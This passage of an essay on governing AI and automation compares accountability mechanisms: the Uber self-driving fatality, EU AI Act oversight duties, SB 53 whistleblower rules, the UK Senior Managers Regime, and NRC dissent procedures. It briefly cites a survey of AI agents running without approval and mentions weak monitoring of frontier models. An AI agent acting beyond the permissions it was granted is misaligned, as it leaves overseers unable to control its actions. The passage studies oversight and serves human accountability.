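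The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. It kept changing its classification of her and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. After that second, it would brake hard only if it could still avoid the crash. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during tests, because its radar and Uber's might have interfered with each other.

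Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

The NTSB also found that Uber's poor safety culture contributed to the crash. Five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber had also done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that seldom fails. The NTSB's chair called the crash "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company, according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate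 safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019).

The legal consequences were less evenly shared. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (KQED) and recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors later charged her with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Her lawyers said that the company should share the blame, and that she had been looking at Uber's staff messaging app while the show played on another phone (Fox News, *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty*). The NTSB's account of where she was looking contradicts theirs.

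Vasquez fits Elish's concept only in part. Unlike the 737 MAX pilots, she could probably have prevented the fatal crash, so some of the blame was fair. But the NTSB found that people are very poor at watching for rare failures in automation, and Uber had removed most of the safeguards against that weakness. Suppose one operator misses 10 per cent of emergencies despite trying hard, and a second, working independently, would cut this to 1 per cent. Punishing the first operator cannot achieve that reduction, because only the company can put a second person in the car.

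The crash is therefore also an example of the other mismatch. People at Uber decided that one operator per car was enough and approved the one-second delay, and neither decision led to a criminal charge. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car, monitored their attention in real time and kept the factory-fitted braking on, all of which it had the authority to do before the crash.

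### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act tries to prevent the first mismatch by linking oversight duties to powers. Article 14 applies to providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or sell them under their own name. They must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", as well as support.

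The Act has an extra rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, as Blue Note Logic's *Deployers's obligations* sets out. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and border work if they consider it disproportionate.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Those products include medical devices, so a European hospital with a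 CT tool like the bleed detector would have until August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards, which the Commission requested in 2023, were late. The first appeared only in October 2026.

The amendments did not change deployers' main duty. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the consolidated text of July 2026, which still requires competence, training, authority and support. The official text on EUR-Lex does show two related changes. Organisations must still support their staff in learning about AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Commission must also specify by August 2027 where it will limit some of the Act's requirements, possibly including Article 14, for products covered by other EU laws that provide equal protection.

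Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and the amendments "more cosmetic than real". The second criticism is fair for the oversight rules, since organisations have gained time but no clearer idea of what "authority" means. A hospital could argue that a radiologist who can override one flag has enough authority, even though that radiologist cannot suspend the tool.

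Documents alone can make an organisation look compliant. According to IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, teams asked who oversees a system often point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. Laux describes an employer that gives an overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors and then ticks a box for training. He would prefer to test whether overseers can use their instructions as intended, though he accepts that this is slow and expensive. He also notes that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is involved, so an overseer who can't do the job may leave the public worse informed than if there were no overseer. Gaube and colleagues call the same danger an illusion of control, which arises when overseers are responsible for preventing harm but have no means of doing so.

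Under the EU AI Act, a deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The fine falls on the company rather than on individuals. It gives the company a reason to equip its overseers, but the Act does not require the company to name the executive who decided how much authority they would have.

### Duties on frontier developers in Europe and California

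The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to naming decision-makers. Developers that sign its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, agree to divide responsibility for severe risks into four parts. A body such as a board committee oversees how the company manages the risks. Executives who run activities such as research and product development are responsible for the risks those activities create. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and cannot also run those activities. Internal or external auditors check that the arrangement works. This is close to the three lines model, with the board's role added.

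Signatories also promise these people suitable staff, money, information and computing power. The code is more specific about what a responsible person needs than the EU AI Act's rules for deployers, which are weak on this point. But it does not specify who may refuse a release, so a risk officer could have a full staff and still only be able to advise.

The code is a voluntary but practical way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act's binding rules for general-purpose models. Those rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. According to the European Parliament's timeline, only a formal standard would give a developer a legal presumption of compliance, and the Commission had not requested one by October 2026.

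California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish the internal governance practices they use to make sure their safety procedures are carried out. The law leaves the choice of practices to the company, so a developer could comply by explaining that its chief executive makes every decision.

The whistleblower provisions give more direct help to people without decision rights. If an employee works on the risk of critical safety incidents, the developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass reports and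 responses to officers and directors at least quarterly.

Such a channel might have helped the two OpenAI employees who told executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly. Their emails went to the people who wanted the tests to continue, whereas a formal report could have reached the directors. But the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. An employee who notices weak monitoring may not know whether it could lead to anything that serious. A quarterly summary is also too slow for a problem that develops over a few weeks. Other staff, such as a product engineer who discovers a danger by chance, must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

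### Naming a decision owner in British finance

After the 2008 financial crisis, senior British bankers often escaped responsibility by saying that they hadn't known about a problem or that a committee had made the decision. The parliamentary commission that criticised the three lines model also recommended making individuals answerable. The resulting Senior Managers Regime began in March 2016 for banks and later covered insurers and most other financial firms.

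A firm must get a regulator's approval before someone takes on a senior management function, such as chief executive, head of risk or head of operations. Each holder has a written statement of responsibilities. Banks and larger firms also keep a map of how these responsibilities fit together, so that regulators can spot gaps. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban that manager. To do so, they must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament first planned to put the burden of proof on managers, but dropped the idea before it took effect.

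The case of Carlos Abarca, TSB Bank's chief information officer, is the closest to an AI deployment. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system, and the failures that followed locked many customers out of their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined Abarca £81,620 for not doing enough to check whether the supplier running the system was ready. The case established that a technology executive can't rely on a supplier's assurances alone. A hospital manager who accepts a vendor's word about an AI tool is in a similar position but doesn't face the same personal risk.

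In the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. This is limited evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator and there was no comparison group. An earlier review by the Financial Conduct Authority, the other main regulator, found that firms often couldn't explain what misconduct would look like in their own business. Fines against senior managers have also been rare, which could mean that the threat of fines deters misconduct or that breaches are hard to prove. In July 2025, the government and regulators proposed changes intended to halve the regime's administrative burden.

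Making someone accountable for AI doesn't give them the knowledge to oversee it. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 84 per cent of financial firms said they had a person accountable for their approach to AI. Yet 46 per cent said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, often because the technology came from outside suppliers. An accountable manager at a firm with only partial understanding has clear responsibility and formal authority, but may have little real authority over what the AI does.

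### A person, a date, a number and a tested stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed in October 2026 that organisations which build, fund, regulate or use frontier AI should say in public who inside them can stop it, who outside them checks their decisions, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. To count as an answer, each reply must contain four things:

- a named person who owns the decision, rather than a committee or a job title;
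- the date on which the arrangement began or will begin;
- a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- a stop that somebody has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has.

These requirements would make it harder to pass off vague statements as policy. For example, OpenAI's announcements about Astra would fail the first requirement because they don't name the person who accepted the remaining risk.

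A decision record, written before anyone acts, would support each answer. It would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, whether the decision could still be reversed, and what happened afterwards. An independent supervisor would read the full record. The public would see a summary that named the decision owner but not the objectors, so that junior staff could object safely. The record would also have to cover earlier decisions, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, because these may settle the outcome before a release.

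AI agents need an extra entry because an agent can keep following an instruction long after the person who gave it has changed jobs. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give each agent a named owner, a stated purpose, only the permissions it needs and an expiry date. They cite a survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had found agents running without approval, but they warn that the figure is rough and that a company selling control tools commissioned the survey.

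Their most important warning is that a record can't create accountability by itself. A record makes decision-makers answerable, meaning that they have to explain themselves. Accountability also requires that a poor explanation can have consequences, such as a correction, compensation or a penalty. Without them, "the name is decoration". British senior managers face such consequences, as do Qualified Persons, who can lose their careers over a certificate. An AI executive named in a voluntary register may face nothing worse than embarrassment.

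Stronger consequences can make people too cautious. A surgeon, for example, can keep their patients' death rate low by refusing the sickest. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge people by how they decided rather than by the outcome. An executive could defend a decision that ended badly if they had disclosed the evidence, admitted the uncertainty and replied to objections in writing, but not if they had ignored a warning. This standard is sensible but hard to apply after a disaster, when reviewers know which warning was right.

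Naming one person could also create a new crumple zone higher up. If a board sets a launch date and understaffs the safety team, the executive who signs the release may take the blame for both decisions. The proposal is meant to prevent this by keeping the wider chain of evidence and decisions in the record, which works only if the record includes the board's own decisions.

Rosenbacke and colleagues report no trial of their proposal. They collected fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to the engineer's stamp, but present them as illustrations rather than proof that the same arrangements would work for AI. Three of the four researchers disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could gain if companies adopted such records.

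### Formal dissent at the US nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has decades of experience with written objections. An employee who disagrees with a technical or policy decision can file a "differing professional opinion". If the NRC accepts it for review, managers set up a panel of people who weren't involved in the decision, and the employee can suggest candidates for one of the seats. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides and replies in writing. The employee can then appeal to the agency's top staff official, or in some cases to its chair.

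Michael Peck, a former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this process in July 2013. After studies of nearby earthquake faults, he argued that the plant should not operate until its owner had shown that essential equipment could withstand the shaking the faults might cause. A panel disagreed with him, a senior manager rejected his opinion in May 2014, and his appeal failed in September. Peck got a reasoned answer at two levels, but the process took 14 months, and the plant kept running throughout with no change to its operation.

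An earlier objection had more effect but took far longer. In 1991 Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, warned that the agency was underestimating the danger of leaks from cracked steam generator tubes. The NRC's independent committee of reactor safety experts did not review his case until 2000, almost ten years later. In its report the next year, the committee found merit in several of his concerns and recommended further work, which the NRC added to its research plans.

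An internal NRC study of reprisals, completed in 2018, recorded employees who believed that raising concerns had damaged their careers. Such accounts can't establish how often managers punished anyone, but fear alone is enough to keep people from using a formal route. The NRC usually receives only a few differing professional opinions a year from a staff of thousands. That could mean informal discussion settles most disagreements, or that employees don't think a formal objection is worth the trouble.

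These cases suggest that a dissent process is good at producing reasons and preserving a minority view but much worse at changing a decision quickly, so it suits questions that can wait. An operator who sees an AI agent attacking another company instead needs the authority to stop the agent.

### A record of disagreement for one AI tool

Suppose a hospital wants to start using the CT bleed detector on patients who have just had brain surgery. A medical physicist tests it on 40 local scans that show a bleed after surgery, and it misses 6 of them, or 15 per cent. The vendor's figure for missed bleeds is 8 per cent. The table shows how the hospital could record the disagreement.

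| Entry | What it must contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objection | The claim, the evidence and the change requested | The physicist reports the 6 misses and asks the hospital not to use the tool on these scans |
| Written reply | Acceptance or rejection, with reasons | The clinical lead rejects the request because the sample is small and a radiologist reads every scan |
| Decision owner | One named person with the power to grant the request | The clinical lead for imaging |
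| Time limit | A deadline, and what happens until then | Five working days, during which the tool stays off for these scans |
| Next level | A named person who can reverse the decision and isn't responsible for the launch date | The medical director, who has ten working days and consults a radiologist the physicist helped to choose |
| Outcome | The final decision, what changed and when someone will check it | The tool stays off until a test on 200 archived scans with bleeds |

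Both sides have a reasonable case. If the vendor's figure were right, a test on 40 bleeds would still produce six or more misses about one time in ten. The larger test, on 200 bleeds, could settle the matter, because it should produce about 16 misses at the vendor's rate and about 30 at the rate the physicist found. Writing down the reasons makes it easier to see that the two sides disagree about a number they can measure.

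Whether the tool runs during the waiting period determines who benefits from delay. If it were already running on these scans and stayed on until the clinical lead replied, the lead could keep it running by not replying. Keeping it off gives the lead a reason to answer quickly, but it also lets the physicist delay a useful tool with a weak objection. The deadlines limit that delay to three weeks unless the medical director extends it. The hospital's rule would be wrong for a system that is dangerous to switch off, such as one that guides aircraft. The operator might restrict such a system instead of halting it.

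If the clinical lead misses the deadline, the objection should go to the next level automatically. Otherwise the physicist would have to complain about the clinical lead as well as the tool. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar route for AI developers, from a named senior person to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

The hospital board could review the records twice a year, counting the late replies and the decisions that changed after an objection. It should also check the objectors' later appraisals and promotions, since the NRC's experience suggests that a well-designed form won't help much if people expect to suffer for using it. If the clinical lead keeps missing deadlines or rejecting objections without reasons, the board can give the decision to someone else.
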